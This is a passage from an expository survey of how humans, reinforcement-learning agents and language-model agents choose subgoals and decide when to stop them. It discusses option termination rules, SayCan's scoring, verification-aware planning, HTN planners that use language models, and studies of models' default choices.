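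In the third experiment, two groups of 100 people chose freely between subgoals that offered about the same progress and immediate effort but led to different amounts of planning later, and then had to finish the tower. In both groups, strategies that accounted for later effort predicted the choices better than the strategy based only on the next subgoal. Versions based on progress alone or effort alone predicted the choices less well than those based on both. Even the best strategies left much of the predictable variation unexplained, and about a quarter of participants said they rarely or never thought about later effort.

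### Saved effort as an unstated preference

The instruction to rebuild a tower doesn't specify how hard to think. People who choose an easier subgoal over one that makes more progress are making that trade-off themselves, and *λ* measures how much weight they give to saving effort. In the simulations, higher values of *λ* led to more dead ends, so saving effort could mean failing to rebuild the tower.

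A planner who ignored the time thinking takes would never start building. This is a good reason to give effort some weight, but it doesn't determine how much. Someone stacking blocks for fun and someone planning an operation can face equally difficult planning problems and reasonably give effort different weights, because a poor result matters more in the operation. Binder and colleagues didn't test what changes *λ*. They suggest varying time pressure or memory load, both of which affect how burdensome thinking is. The importance of the result could also change *λ*.

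In both studies, the person who saved the effort also lived with the result. A travel agent who sends every client through a familiar hub may be making the same trade-off as the person walking to the café, but the agent saves planning time while the clients spend extra hours in transit. The clients may never learn that the agent made a choice.

Neither study could show how people weigh effort against harm to someone else. Correa and colleagues placed the icons at random so that distance on the screen wouldn't guide people's choices, and nothing happened to anyone at any of the places. Binder and colleagues set aside considerations such as the cost of materials and offered people only two subgoals at a time. These controls help isolate planning effort, but they also remove most of the reasons people might accept a harder plan. Gridworlds have a similar limit, because harm doesn't lower the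 agent's reward unless the reward function includes it.

A small change to the network task would test this. The connections would stay the same, but travellers would have to break a promise to pass through the best-connected place. The extra steps and planning time that people accepted to avoid that place would show how much weight they give to keeping the promise relative to saving effort.

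## When a learned skill should stop: results from reinforcement learning

An agent with a subgoal and a way to reach it still needs a rule for when to stop. In an option, this rule is the termination function *β*, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. It might be 1 at the door of the bus station and 0 everywhere else.

The three main reasons to stop a skill are reaching the subgoal, running out of time, and finding a better option. A robot sent to fetch a cup might stop once it holds the cup, after two minutes, or when someone calls for help. Someone has to set how close to the subgoal is close enough, how long is too long, and how much better an alternative must be.

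The simplest way to stop a skill is to set a time limit. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), a controller picks an option and how many steps to run it, choosing from the powers of two from 1 to 128. The agent does not learn a termination function. A 70-step job needs either one 128-step run or several shorter runs in a row, and anyone who wants the agent to do something else at step 10 of a 128-step run has to wait for the run to end.

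### How close counts as reached

An agent moving through continuous space will almost never land exactly on its goal, so designers accept a near miss. The usual test counts goal *g* as reached in state *s* if

*D*(*f*(*s*), *g*) < *ε*,

where *f* picks out the features that matter, *D* measures distance, and *ε* is the tolerance. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent earns 0 at every step until it passes this test. It then earns 1 and the episode ends.

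*Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (2023) uses a tolerance of 0.2 in a four-room world and 0.1 for a simulated lunar lander. For the lander, only position counts towards success. The table applies both tolerances to two invented landings with the goal at (0, 0).

| Position | Speed | Distance from goal | Reached at 0.2 | Reached at 0.1 | Reached at 0.1 if speed counts too |
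|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.09) | 0 | 0.15 | Yes | No | No |
| (0.03, 0.04) | 0.3 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes | No |

The lander at (0.12, 0.09) passes at one tolerance and fails at the other. The other lander is closer but still moving, so whether it passes depends on whether *f* includes speed. If it does, the designer also has to decide how heavily to weight speed relative to distance. If the two count equally, the combined distance is √(0.05² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.30, which fails. If speed is first divided by five, the combined distance is about 0.08, which passes.

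Leaving a feature out of a goal can be deliberate. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a robot with coordinates *x*, *y* and *z* that should reach a given *x* and *z* whatever its *y*. If *y* were the height of a delivery drone, the drone would meet such a goal while still hovering above the doorstep with its parcel.

Some choices of tolerance are plain mistakes. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (2022) points out that an agent can reach one goal in a state from which it can't reach the next. For example, a robot wedged against a door frame might count as being at the doorway. As with Dietterich's badly scored exits, anyone who accepts the larger goal would agree to exclude that state.

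Designers also have to decide whether reaching the goal ends the episode. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes the value an agent learns as measuring either how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal, in which case the episode ends when the agent gets there, or how likely the agent is to be at the goal in future, in which case the episode need not end.

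Suppose one robot reaches a door in 5 steps and rolls past it, while another takes 8 steps and stays there. Each step at the door earns a reward of 1, discounted by 10 percent for each step of delay. If the episode ends on arrival, the fast robot scores 0.59 and the slow one 0.43. If the episode continues indefinitely, the fast robot still scores 0.59, but the slow one scores 4.3.

### Stopping because something better has turned up

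The algorithm in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) learns *β* from the task reward, so nobody has to define a subgoal. When an option arrives in a state, the agent compares two estimates: *Q*, the expected future reward if the option continues, and *V*, the expected future reward if the agent stops it and chooses again. Since the option stops with probability *β*, the expected value on arrival is

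(1 − *β*)*Q* + *βV* = *Q* − *β*(*Q* − *V*).

The difference *Q* − *V* is the advantage of staying. Learning makes stopping more likely when this advantage is negative, because raising *β* then increases the expected value, and less likely when it is positive. For example, if staying is worth 9.7 and switching is worth 10, the advantage is −0.3, so learning pushes *β* towards 1.

In practice, this rule tends to make options very short. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and found that *β*, the probability of stopping, quickly rose to 100 percent, so each option lasted one step. One cause is that an agent choosing again can usually pick the best option. The current option can't be worth more than that, so little pushes *β* down. Estimation errors add to the problem, because any error that makes another option look better gives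 the agent a reason to stop.

### A margin for steadiness

Harb and colleagues added a deliberation cost *η*, a penalty applied whenever the agent switches options. The learning rule adds *η* to the advantage, *Q* − *V*, so *β* rises only if the sum is negative. If *Q* is 9.7 and *V* is 10, then with *η* at 0 the sum is −0.3 and the option stops. With *η* at 0.5 the sum is 0.2, and the option keeps running although switching would earn more. A designer who sets *η* to 0.5 accepts an expected loss of up to 0.5 at each such decision in return for steadier behaviour.

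The justification comes from Simon's work on bounded rationality. Harb and colleagues assume that choosing an option takes computation and that following one takes almost none, so longer options require less computation per step on average. They also say that longer options are easier to interpret and that the margin can correct for errors in the estimates.

These reasons support different margins. If the estimates are often wrong by 0.5, a gap of 0.3 is weak evidence that switching is better, and measurements of the error could help set *η*. Computing time is measurable too, but someone has to decide how much reward a second of it is worth. How much reward to give up for behaviour that people can follow is a value judgment. In the experiments, the researchers picked a range of margins to suit the general scale of the values in the games, rather than deriving them from any of these quantities.

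The table shows final scores without a deliberation cost, alongside the lowest and highest final scores from nine settings that had one. Those settings differed in the size of the margin and in whether the agent counted the cost of later switches.

| Game | No cost | Lowest with a cost | Highest with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 285 | 880 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 700 | 8,700 |
| Breakout | 395 | 182 | 430 |
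| Hero | 2,625 | 0 | 20,100 |

In each of the four games, the agent scored higher with at least one margin than with no deliberation cost, but lower with at least one other. Scores didn't rise steadily as the margin increased. In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the agent with a deliberation cost kept its options for long stretches and ended them at some intersections.

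A margin's effect also depends on the units of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the task stays the same but 9.7 and 10 become 97 and 100. The gap is now 3, so a margin of 0.5 no longer keeps the option running. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem with simulated walking robots in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*. The gains from a deliberation cost weren't proportional to *η*, which they attributed to reward scales that differ across tasks and change during training. They suggested learning *η* instead of setting it by hand.

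### Options that end in predictable places

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, removed the task reward from the stopping rule. The reward still trains what the agent does during an option, but the termination function is trained to make the final state predictable, by minimizing the entropy of the states in which the option ends, averaged over its starting states. The entropy is 0 if the option always ends at one door, and higher if its endings are spread over several.

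Predictable endings make planning easier because the planner has fewer outcomes to consider. But this objective doesn't determine where an option should end, since always ending in the same state gives an entropy of 0, whichever state it is. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that the learning process selects the state. In a small test, it favoured the state the agent visited most, as long as the initial probability of stopping there was not too low. In the hospital example, that state could be the corridor outside the patients' rooms.

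In a four-room maze where the goal moved every 20 episodes, agents trained with this method performed better throughout training than agents using option-critic plus a deliberation cost, averaged over all the settings tried. They usually learned options that stopped in small, distinct regions, while the option-critic agents tended to learn options that stopped everywhere or nowhere.

A separate planning test used sets of four options with varying end points. Planning was generally faster when the endings were more predictable. The options learned by the termination critic did about as well as the better sets of options aimed at random goals, while those from option-critic were only slightly better than primitive actions alone. This is evidence that predictable endings help a planner in one maze.

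### An agent that always stops

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) found that an option-critic agent generally does no worse when it stops its option after every step, although it should do worse if learned stopping improves performance. This paper is separate from Liu and Jing's study of agents that finish each subtask.

The first result covers an agent that uses the same estimates to choose options and to decide when to stop them. *V* is then the value of the best option, so the current option's value can't exceed it. If ties count as a reason to stop, the learned rule stops the current option at every step, even when that option is the best one and the agent immediately picks it again.

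The second result covers an agent that gives little-tried options a bonus when choosing, but ignores the bonus when deciding whether to stop. In the paper's example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 0.5. Each option contains two actions, and the agent first tries every action once. There is a 1 in 16 chance that both tries of the good option give 0, which leaves the agent estimating the good option at 0 and the bad one at 0.5. Whenever the bonus then favours trying the good option again, the stopping rule keeps the bad one running because its estimate is higher, so the agent never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate of the good option.

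Averaged over all outcomes, the agent loses at least (*T* − 2)/64 over *T* steps compared with always using the good option. An agent that always stops loses at most about 64 ln *T* + 2. After a million steps, the first agent's loss is at least 15,600 and the second's is at most about 890.

Liu and Jing also prove that always stopping turns the two-level agent into an ordinary agent whose actions are pairs of an option and an action, so existing guarantees for ordinary agents apply to it. They don't claim that always stopping is best in every case. If the current option is already the best, a rule that blocks exploration keeps the agent from trying worse ones.

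Their theorem is compatible with the earlier finding that an agent loses nothing by switching when something better is available, because that finding assumes the agent knows the true values, whereas the theorem covers an agent that is still estimating them.

They then trained agents on a four-room grid, with 350 runs per setting. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal after training, counting at most 1,000 steps, when each step gives a reward of −1.

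| Number of options | Learned stopping | Always stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

More options helped a great deal, but the difference between the two kinds of agent was within the margin of error in every row. Liu and Jing compared performance late in training with the original reward, which the agent gets only at the goal. Agents that learned when to stop took 12 to 24 percent fewer steps with two options, about the same number with four, and 11 to 37 percent more with eight. Neural-network versions showed no consistent pattern.

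The extra options helped because any single option often got stuck on a wrong action. Option-critic's usual settings multiply small differences in estimated value by 250 before those differences affect the choice of action, so one lucky trial can permanently fix an option's action in a state. In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59 percent of states, regardless of the number of options. But with eight options, all of them were stuck in only 4 percent of states.

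Making the agent act at random 10% of the time in the second half of training cut a single option's average from 306.7 steps to 55.4. This is good evidence that long-lasting options weren't the reason option-critic worked on this grid. The analysis covers only stopping rules trained on the task reward, so it leaves open whether a deliberation cost or a predictability objective can do better.

### Learning the switching cost

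Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, propose a way to learn the switching cost that others had set by hand. They first show that the agent can't learn it from return, the total reward after discounting. The cost only subtracts from return, so with everything else fixed, the return is highest when the cost is 0. They therefore train the cost towards a separate target:

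max(0, value of the current option − value of the best other option).

If the current option is worth 10 and the best alternative 9.7, the target is 0.3, which discourages stopping. If the values are reversed, the target is 0 and the option can stop. Unlike a fixed margin of 0.5, this cost isn't meant to keep an option running when the agent estimates that another is better.

The table shows results in a four-room world after 5,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. The flexible cost is an earlier method in which the penalty for stopping shrinks as an option gets longer.

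| Method | Steps to goal | Average length of an option |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed cost, 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Flexible cost | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Learned opportunity cost | **19.1** | 3.0 |

The longest options coincided with the longest routes, so persistence alone didn't help. Ammoura and colleagues also tested the methods in a game where an agent steers a ball around obstacles. After they moved the goal, agents with the learned cost succeeded in 52 percent of the first ten episodes, compared with 18 percent for a fixed cost and 15 percent for the flexible one. Results varied widely between runs.

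The proposal by Ammoura and colleagues only partly addresses Liu and Jing's analysis. It replaces the objective their proofs cover, and its results suggest that an added criterion can improve learning. But Ammoura and colleagues didn't test an agent that always stops. Their agents without a cost came close, with options lasting 1.5 steps on average, and took more steps to reach the goal, though results varied widely between runs. They also didn't test whether more exploration inside the options would remove the advantage, and they leave open whether their method always converges.

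If the values were exact and the agent always picked the best option, the learned cost wouldn't change its behaviour. When the current option is best, the agent continues it, and an agent that always stops would pick it again. When another option is better, both agents switch. Any benefit must therefore come from how the cost affects learning, or from preventing switches caused by exploration and estimation errors.

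### Different rules for the same values

The table compares the stopping rules for an agent that picks the best option whenever it chooses again.

| Stopping rule | Staying is worth 9.7, switching 10 | Staying is worth 10, the best alternative 9.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Return alone | Stop | Either, because the agent would pick the same option again |
| Fixed margin of 0.5 | Continue | Continue |
| Learned opportunity cost | Stop | Continue |
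| Predictable endings | Depends on where the option usually ends | Depends on where the option usually ends |

When the current option is the best one, return doesn't determine whether it should end. A skill that lasts one step can earn as much as one that lasts fifty, so something else has to set its length. The opportunity cost breaks this tie in favour of continuing, while a fixed margin can also keep the option running when switching would earn a higher return. Even Liu and Jing, in their other paper, included a deliberation term in the stopping rule for some of their four-room experiments.

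No added criterion is needed for the battery power used in changing course if the reward already counts it, because the values of 9.7 and 10 then include it. But a nurse walking beside a hospital robot may want it to hold a steady course for reasons the reward leaves out. A margin can serve that preference, though the nurse may want a different margin from the one that produced the best scores in training.

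## How language-model agents write, rank and drop subgoals

A language-model agent writes new subgoals for each request instead of taking them from a file of methods or a set of options. Designers still influence these subgoals through the model's training, the prompt, the tools and the number of alternatives the harness allows.

### One pass through the loop

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent errors, divides an agent's reasoning into three stages. The agent infers what the user intends, splits that intention into subgoals, and makes a plan for each. It can produce all the subgoals at the start, or one per round based on what it has observed. Many agents also compare subgoals, discard some and revise the rest.

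| Step | On the trip to San Francisco | What mainly determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | "Be there tomorrow" becomes "arrive by evening, cheaply" | Training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request |
| Propose subgoals | Compare flights, compare buses | Training, the tool list and any examples in the prompt |
| Rate them | Flights 8 out of 10, buses 7 | The scoring rule and the model that applies it |
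| Drop some | Only flights remain | The search budget, meaning how many alternatives the harness pays to explore |
| Act | Book a seat | The tools and what the harness permits |
| Revise | The flight is full, so look at buses | The harness's rules for retrying and replanning |

In the first row, the agent has added "cheaply" to a request that didn't mention price. Lin and colleagues list incomplete goals as a cause of errors and suggest that agents ask the user for clarification. They also classify omitted, redundant and misordered subgoals as errors. A wrong order is usually a factual mistake, since a traveller can't board before getting a ticket, but whether a subgoal is redundant can depend on the user. Checking the refund policy is a waste of time for someone who is certain to go, but not for someone who may have to cancel.

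### Tools, prompts and examples

Whether an agent is likely to propose a subgoal for which it has no tool depends on the harness. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system that uses a language model to choose a robot's next skill. The paper notes that a model asked how a robot would bring an apple may suggest going to a shop and buying one. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that an agent that splits a task by its meaning alone can produce subtasks that no tool can carry out.

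SayCan prevents this by having the model score only descriptions of skills the robot has. Its designers initially left out opening drawers because the robot did it too unreliably, so no plan could include looking in a drawer. TaReD arranges the agent's tools in a tree by function, and the agent reads the relevant branches before it splits the task. Mao and colleagues report that TaReD's success rate on simulated app tasks was up to 40 percentage points higher than those of the methods they compared it with.

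A prompt can restrict the candidates further. *StructRL* (2026) has a language model split kitchen tasks into subtasks using only the verbs grasp, place, open, close, turn on and turn off. "Wipe the counter" doesn't fit any of these. It also has the model leave out steps in which the robot backs away and keep only those that reflect real progress toward the goal. Someone waiting to use the counter might consider the robot's moving away part of doing the task well.

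Examples in the prompt teach the model how to plan, but they can also influence what it chooses. In a text simulation with 50 instructions, SayCan planned 10 percent correctly with no examples and 88 percent with 17. Much of the failure without examples came from not ending the plan, and the score was 52 percent when the researchers didn't require an ending. They also found that using one object too often in the examples biased the scores for that object. In their prompt, the sample response to a request for snacks was a Twix and some dried fruit.

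In one test of SayCan, a user who had just exercised asked for a drink and a snack to recover, and the robot brought water and an apple. Ahn and colleagues considered this correct because the request implied something healthy. The kitchen also had soda and chips, and another user might have preferred salty chips after sweating. The study counted a plan as successful if two of three raters agreed it could achieve the instruction. SayCan's 84 percent planning success rate therefore doesn't measure how often it chose what the user would have liked best.

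### SayCan's scoring rule

At each step, SayCan scores every skill by multiplying two numbers. The first is the skill's relevance, measured as the probability the language model assigns to its description as the next step. The second is the robot's chance of completing the skill from its current state, as estimated by a separate function. The robot performs the skill with the highest score, adds it to the list of steps so far, and repeats this until "done" has the highest score.

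The rule can favour a less relevant skill that is more likely to work. The last column shows what happens if a designer squares the relevance first.

| | Relevance | Chance of success | Relevance × chance | Relevance² × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First skill | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | **0.18** |
| Second skill | 0.4 | 0.8 | **0.32** | 0.128 |

If the designer raises relevance to the power *k*, the first skill ranks higher when 1.5^*k* is greater than 1.6, that is, when *k* is above about 1.16.

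Ahn and colleagues set *k* to 1 because they assume that a skill that succeeds advances the instruction with a probability equal to its relevance, and that a skill that fails never does. Under these assumptions, the product is proportional to the chance of making progress, while the version with squared relevance is not. Their experiments support including the chance of success, since planning success fell from 84 to 67 percent when they used relevance alone. That comparison doesn't test whether 1 is a better exponent than 1.2.

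Even if the probabilities are accurate, maximizing the chance of progress is a choice. The product gives all progress equal weight. If progress through the first skill were worth 10 percent more to the user, accounting for that would raise its score to 0.33 and rank it first. The product also leaves out how bad a failure would be, so dropping a sponge counts the same as dropping a glass.

Designers also have to convert the robot's raw estimates into chances of success. For picking up objects, SayCan subtracts 0.2, divides by 0.3 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so raw values of 0.35 and 0.44 become the 0.5 and 0.8 in the table. If the designers had subtracted 0.1 and divided by 0.4 instead, the values would become 0.625 and 0.85, and the first skill would win by 0.375 to 0.34. Which conversion is right is a factual question, because researchers can count how often the robot succeeds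 at each raw value.

The designers set the value for stopping to 0.1 so that the robot would stop when no feasible skill remained. This value isn't really a chance of success, because a robot can always stop. Suppose "done" has a relevance of 0.8, and one remaining skill has a relevance of 0.2 and a 0.5 chance of success. The robot continues, because the skill scores 0.10 and "done" scores 0.08. If the designers had set the value to 0.2, "done" would score 0.16 and the robot would stop. The right setting depends partly on whether the user would mind an unfinished job more than an unnecessary step.

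### How far ahead to commit

SayCan chooses one skill at a time. Many later agents also work step by step, following a 2023 design called ReAct that alternates reasoning with actions. Others write a complete plan first. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a harness that turns a request into an ordered list of subtasks and keeps the original request as the goal they must all serve.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in environments the agent could only partly observe. In one test, agents looked for a coin in 100 nine-room floor plans without knowing how the rooms were connected. Cautious agents relied only on what they had been told or had observed. Bold agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned when a move failed.

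The bold and cautious agents solved about the same share of problems. The cautious agents made fewer failed attempts but generally called the language model more often. When the bold agents were given statistics on which rooms were usually next to each other, they needed around 40 percent fewer calls than the cautious ones. They also treated those statistics almost as facts, which would cause trouble if the statistics were wrong.

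Suppose a bold agent makes 6 calls and 4 failed attempts, while a cautious one makes 10 calls and no failed attempts (the figures are invented). The bold agent does better if a failed attempt is less bad than an extra call. That is probably true of walking into a wall in a simulation, but not of buying a non-refundable ticket for a connection that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues recommend caution in unfamiliar settings where the stakes are high. They also note that the choice between boldness and caution is often implicit in how an agent works.

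Recursive designs start with a rough plan and fill in the details later. In *ReCAP* (2025), the model writes an ordered list but attempts only the first item. If that item is too large for a single action, the model splits it, and it revises the remaining items after each attempt. *ReAcTree* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives each subgoal its own agent, which can create further subgoals and looks up stored examples of similar subgoals.

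Splitting tasks this way lets the agent use what it learns as it works, but it gives the first item extra influence. An agent that books a flight before looking for a hotel has to find a hotel that fits the flight. A traveller who mainly wants to stay near a sick parent might prefer to choose the hotel first. The level of detail can matter too. "Book a flight" settles the mode of travel, which "arrange transport" leaves open, so the point at which the agent splits the task affects what a user could notice and change.

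### Search with self-rating

Some agents search over several short, imagined sequences of actions before acting. Huang and colleagues mention LATS and FLARE as examples. In a typical search, the model proposes several next steps, an evaluator rates them, and the harness expands the highest-rated ones. When no outside test is available, the model may have to rate its own proposals.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies 3,455 descriptions of agent behaviour from 211 papers. The most common specific activity, at 8.0 percent, was evaluating something without a known right answer. This figure reflects what researchers write about, so it doesn't show how often agents in use make such evaluations.

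Suppose a model rates flights 8, buses 7 and trains 6, and the harness keeps the best two. It drops trains before finding a sleeper service that would save the traveller a hotel bill and raise the rating for trains to 9. If the limit had been three, it would have found the sleeper. Exploring the third option takes computing time, so whoever sets the limit decides how much computing time to use for the chance of a better trip.

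A model that rates its own options can also apply the same bias twice. If training has made it favour flights, it may list more flights and then rate them higher. A larger budget would keep more options but wouldn't correct the ratings. Asking "Which is most likely to work?" can also produce a different order from asking "Which would this traveller like best?"

### Subgoals with tests attached

Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, have the planner write each subtask and tests for it. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are plain-language instructions for another model to apply. A result must pass every test. If it fails, the system tries the subtask up to three times and then writes a new plan.

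The table compares this system, VeriMAP, with two alternatives. The first also splits the task but uses a general-purpose checker. The second is a single agent running on GPT-4.1, the same model VeriMAP's planner uses.

| Type of task | VeriMAP | Plan with a general checker | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | **40.5%** | 28.4% | 36.5% |
| Olympiad mathematics | **41.2%** | 29.0% | 40.8% |
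| Questions that require several articles | **78.2%** | 77.6% | 68.4% |

The tests seem to help most where a program can check the answer. VeriMAP ran about 14 Python tests per task on the programming problems, compared with one for every four tasks on the article questions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it answered 64.6 percent of the article questions correctly, compared with 79.0 percent for the general checker and 84.4 percent for a single agent. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence of what current agents would achieve.

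When a result must pass every test, failing any one of them is enough to reject it. A booking with a badly formatted date fails just as a booking to the wrong city does. Xu and colleagues leave it to future work to weight the tests by importance.

The agents that carry out VeriMAP's subtasks never see the original request. If a traveller mentions a bad knee and the planner leaves it out of the instructions and tests, the agent booking the seat has no reason to choose one with more legroom. This design keeps each subtask simple, but the agents learn what the user cares about only through the planner. OneDayAgent guards against such omissions by keeping the original request as a shared aim.

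### Language models that fill gaps in a task network

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) combines written methods with a language model. The planner tries the written methods first. If none leads to a plan, it sends ChatGPT the task, the current state and the available actions, and requests a sequence of actions. Each task has declared effects, such as "the package is at its destination".

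The planner checks those effects by adding a verifier, a step that changes nothing and has the task's effects as its preconditions. If the effects don't hold, the verifier can't run and the planner rejects the sequence. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that any plan the planner returns achieves the declared effects, assuming the domain describes its actions correctly. They tested the planner on one problem in each of three domains. With some methods removed, it found a plan within five attempts every time and never returned a plan for the unsolvable versions.

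In the San Francisco example, this check would admit plans that the written methods excluded. Suppose the traveller has no money, so the bus and train methods both fail at buying a ticket. The action list still contains hitchhiking, getting into a bus and getting out of it. If ChatGPT suggests hitchhiking or riding without a ticket, the verifier accepts it because the traveller ends up in San Francisco. The author could rule out riding without a ticket by adding "the fare is paid" to the task's effects, but would have to think of doing so. The planner also returns the first plan that passes, without comparing its cost or side effects with other plans'.

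A later version stores the model's output. In an example from *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025), ChatGPT generates a plan for a drone to rescue a survivor named Maria. After the plan passes the check, the planner replaces the names with variables and uses the result as a method for rescuing John.

To find out when a new method applies, the planner works backwards from the task's effects. For the free bus ride, being in San Francisco requires getting out of the bus there, which requires being on the bus, which requires being in Phoenix when a bus is leaving. Nothing in this chain requires the traveller to be out of money. The stored method would therefore also apply to travellers who can pay, and whether they ride without a ticket would depend on the order in which the planner tries its methods.

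Xu and Muñoz-Avila found that storing methods reduced calls to ChatGPT without reducing the number of problems solved. But they deleted the learned methods after each problem, so the experiments didn't show what happens as methods accumulate over many users.

Other researchers give the language model a narrower role. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), as its title indicates, uses a language model to generate heuristics, which are estimates that guide a planner's search. If a heuristic only changes the order of the search, it can affect which plan the planner finds first but not which plans the methods permit.

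### Finding out what an agent might propose

Anyone who can read the methods that Rizzo and colleagues wrote for their rescue boat can see whom it rescues first, and can object. If the boat finds no plan for its goal, it waits until the situation changes. The researchers suggest that ChatHTN could supply a plan in such cases. The boat could then help people its methods don't cover, but it might also do things the researchers would have forbidden.

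Designers have no complete list of the subgoals a language model might propose. They can read the prompt and the tool list, which set limits, and they can run the agent repeatedly to see what it usually suggests, but rare proposals are hard to find this way. If a subgoal appears in 1 percent of runs, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 runs will miss it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Rewording the request could change these odds.

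Gao and colleagues built a tool that labels each step in the record of an agent's work, as planning, evaluating or deciding, for example. The labels can show that an agent considered a bus and chose a flight, but the tool can't label a train option that the agent never wrote down. A planner's stored methods are easier to inspect than these records, because the planner saves them in the same form as methods written by people. An author who checks them before the next trip could find the free bus ride and delete it.

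## Experiments on the choices language models make when the user has not chosen

Several research teams have studied how agents handle open choices by repeatedly giving them requests that more than one answer would satisfy, such as "i need a database, what should i use", and counting the answers. A model's most common answer is its default. A default doesn't by itself reveal a value judgment, because a model could favour one answer for at least three reasons.

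### Three explanations of a default

Suppose an agent always books the same bus company from Phoenix to San Francisco. If the traveller wants to arrive as early as possible and that company has the fastest bus, the default is a sound technical judgment that anyone who accepts the goal would agree with. The agent may instead choose the company because its name appears most often in the model's training data. Or it would be a preference if the model regularly chose wide seats over low fares when the traveller had mentioned neither.

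| Explanation | What the choice follows | Control that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical judgment | Facts that bear on the stated goal | Change the facts so that another option serves the goal better, and see whether the choice changes |
| Frequency in the training data | Names and phrases common in similar text | Keep each option's properties but swap the names, and see whether the choice follows the name |
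| Preference | A property that the goal leaves open | Use invented names and equally suitable options, vary the property, and see whether the choice follows it |

The explanations can overlap. If most travel writing praises wide seats, the training data may have produced the model's preference for them. The controls show only what a choice depends on now. Finding the source of that dependence would require training otherwise identical models on different text.

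### Everyday tasks in 2024

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues gave 30 tasks to six models and to 100 people in the United States for *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025). The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and each did every task 100 times in August and September 2024. Their makers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages describe older models.

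The researchers decided in advance which of seven values each task might reveal, such as environmentalism in choosing a flight. They told the models to answer in a fixed format so that scripts could read the choices. The data therefore record which option a model chose, and the link to a value is the researchers' interpretation.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket at a farmers' market for $50, not at a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 100%, the others 5% or less |
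| Buy a battery for $15 from a shop that doesn't sell user data, not for $12.50 from one that does | 70% | All 100% |
| Take the most eco-friendly of four flights, at a higher price | 28% | Claude and Llama 3.1 about 50%, the others 0–17% |
| Add a tip to a restaurant bill (average) | 19.1% | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini) |
| Divide students into two study groups (average gap between the groups' mean scores) | 6.2 | GPT-4o 4.6, the others 17.2–28.0 |

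On every task, at least one model's answers differed significantly from people's, and on 21 tasks all six models' answers did. The models also differed among themselves on 27 tasks.

The two purchases show that five of the models weren't simply choosing the lowest price. They rarely paid 11 percent more for the farmers' market but always paid 20 percent more for privacy. A preference for privacy over local trade would explain these choices, but so would a limit on the extra dollars spent, because the market cost $5 extra and the private shop only $2.50. Varying both premiums would separate these explanations.

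In April 2025 the researchers repeated a few tasks with changes. Rewording the prompts didn't change most results. Reordering the options substantially changed what all six models chose, although no order brought them close to people's answers. This effect of order is evidence against a stable preference in the multiple-choice tasks, since a model that ranked flights by emissions would pick the same flight wherever it appeared in the list. Order can't explain the results of the 19 tasks, out of 30, that had no ordered options.

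Two other changes tested specific explanations:

- One task was to make an email more professional when its signature quoted the Quran. People kept the quotation 46 percent of the time, Claude 27 percent and Gemini never, while the other four models always or almost always kept it. When the researchers substituted quotations from other religions, Claude's behaviour changed starkly. A general rule against religious quotations in work email would have treated them alike. The swap doesn't show whether Claude favoured some religions or had seen some quotations more often in signatures.
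- When the prompt placed the restaurant in Japan, where people consider tipping rude, the models tipped only slightly less. Sound judgment about local custom would have lowered the tip to nothing.

Some differences between people's and models' answers may reflect assumptions about facts. When asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next, 56 percent of people suggested English, but no model ever did. The models might have assumed that the person already knew English, since the question was in English.

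A model's mix of choices can also differ from people's and still suit most users. An agent that always bought the battery from the private shop would have matched 70 percent of the people in the study. An agent that copied the overall split, buying there in a random 70 percent of cases, would have matched only 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Arunasalam and colleagues accordingly argue that an assistant should follow the values of the particular person it is helping. They also note that participants spent no real money and may have noticed the ethical theme and adjusted their answers.

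### Which tools a coding agent picks

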